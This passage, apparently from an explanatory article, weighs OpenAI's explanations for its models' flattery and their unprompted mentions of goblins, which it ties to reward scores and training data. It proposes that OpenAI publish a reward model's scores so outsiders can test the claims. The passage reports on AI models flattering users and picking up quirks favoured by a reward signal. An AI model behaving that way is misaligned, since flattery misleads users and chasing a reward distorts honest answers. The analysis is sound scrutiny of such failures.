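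OpenAI's explanations for the flattery and the goblins are harder to check than the behaviour itself, because they rest on reward scores, training data and intermediate models that it has not published. The researchers who balanced preference data for length, or trained models on warm and cold versions of the same answers, could compare two runs that differed in one respect. OpenAI may have done the same privately, but its accounts rely mostly on what else changed at about the same time as the behaviour. Both explanations are plausible and fit the researchers' experiments. OpenAI could let outsiders test a central claim about the goblins without releasing a model, by publishing the Nerdy reward's scores for a few hundred pairs of answers that differ only in whether they mention a goblin.
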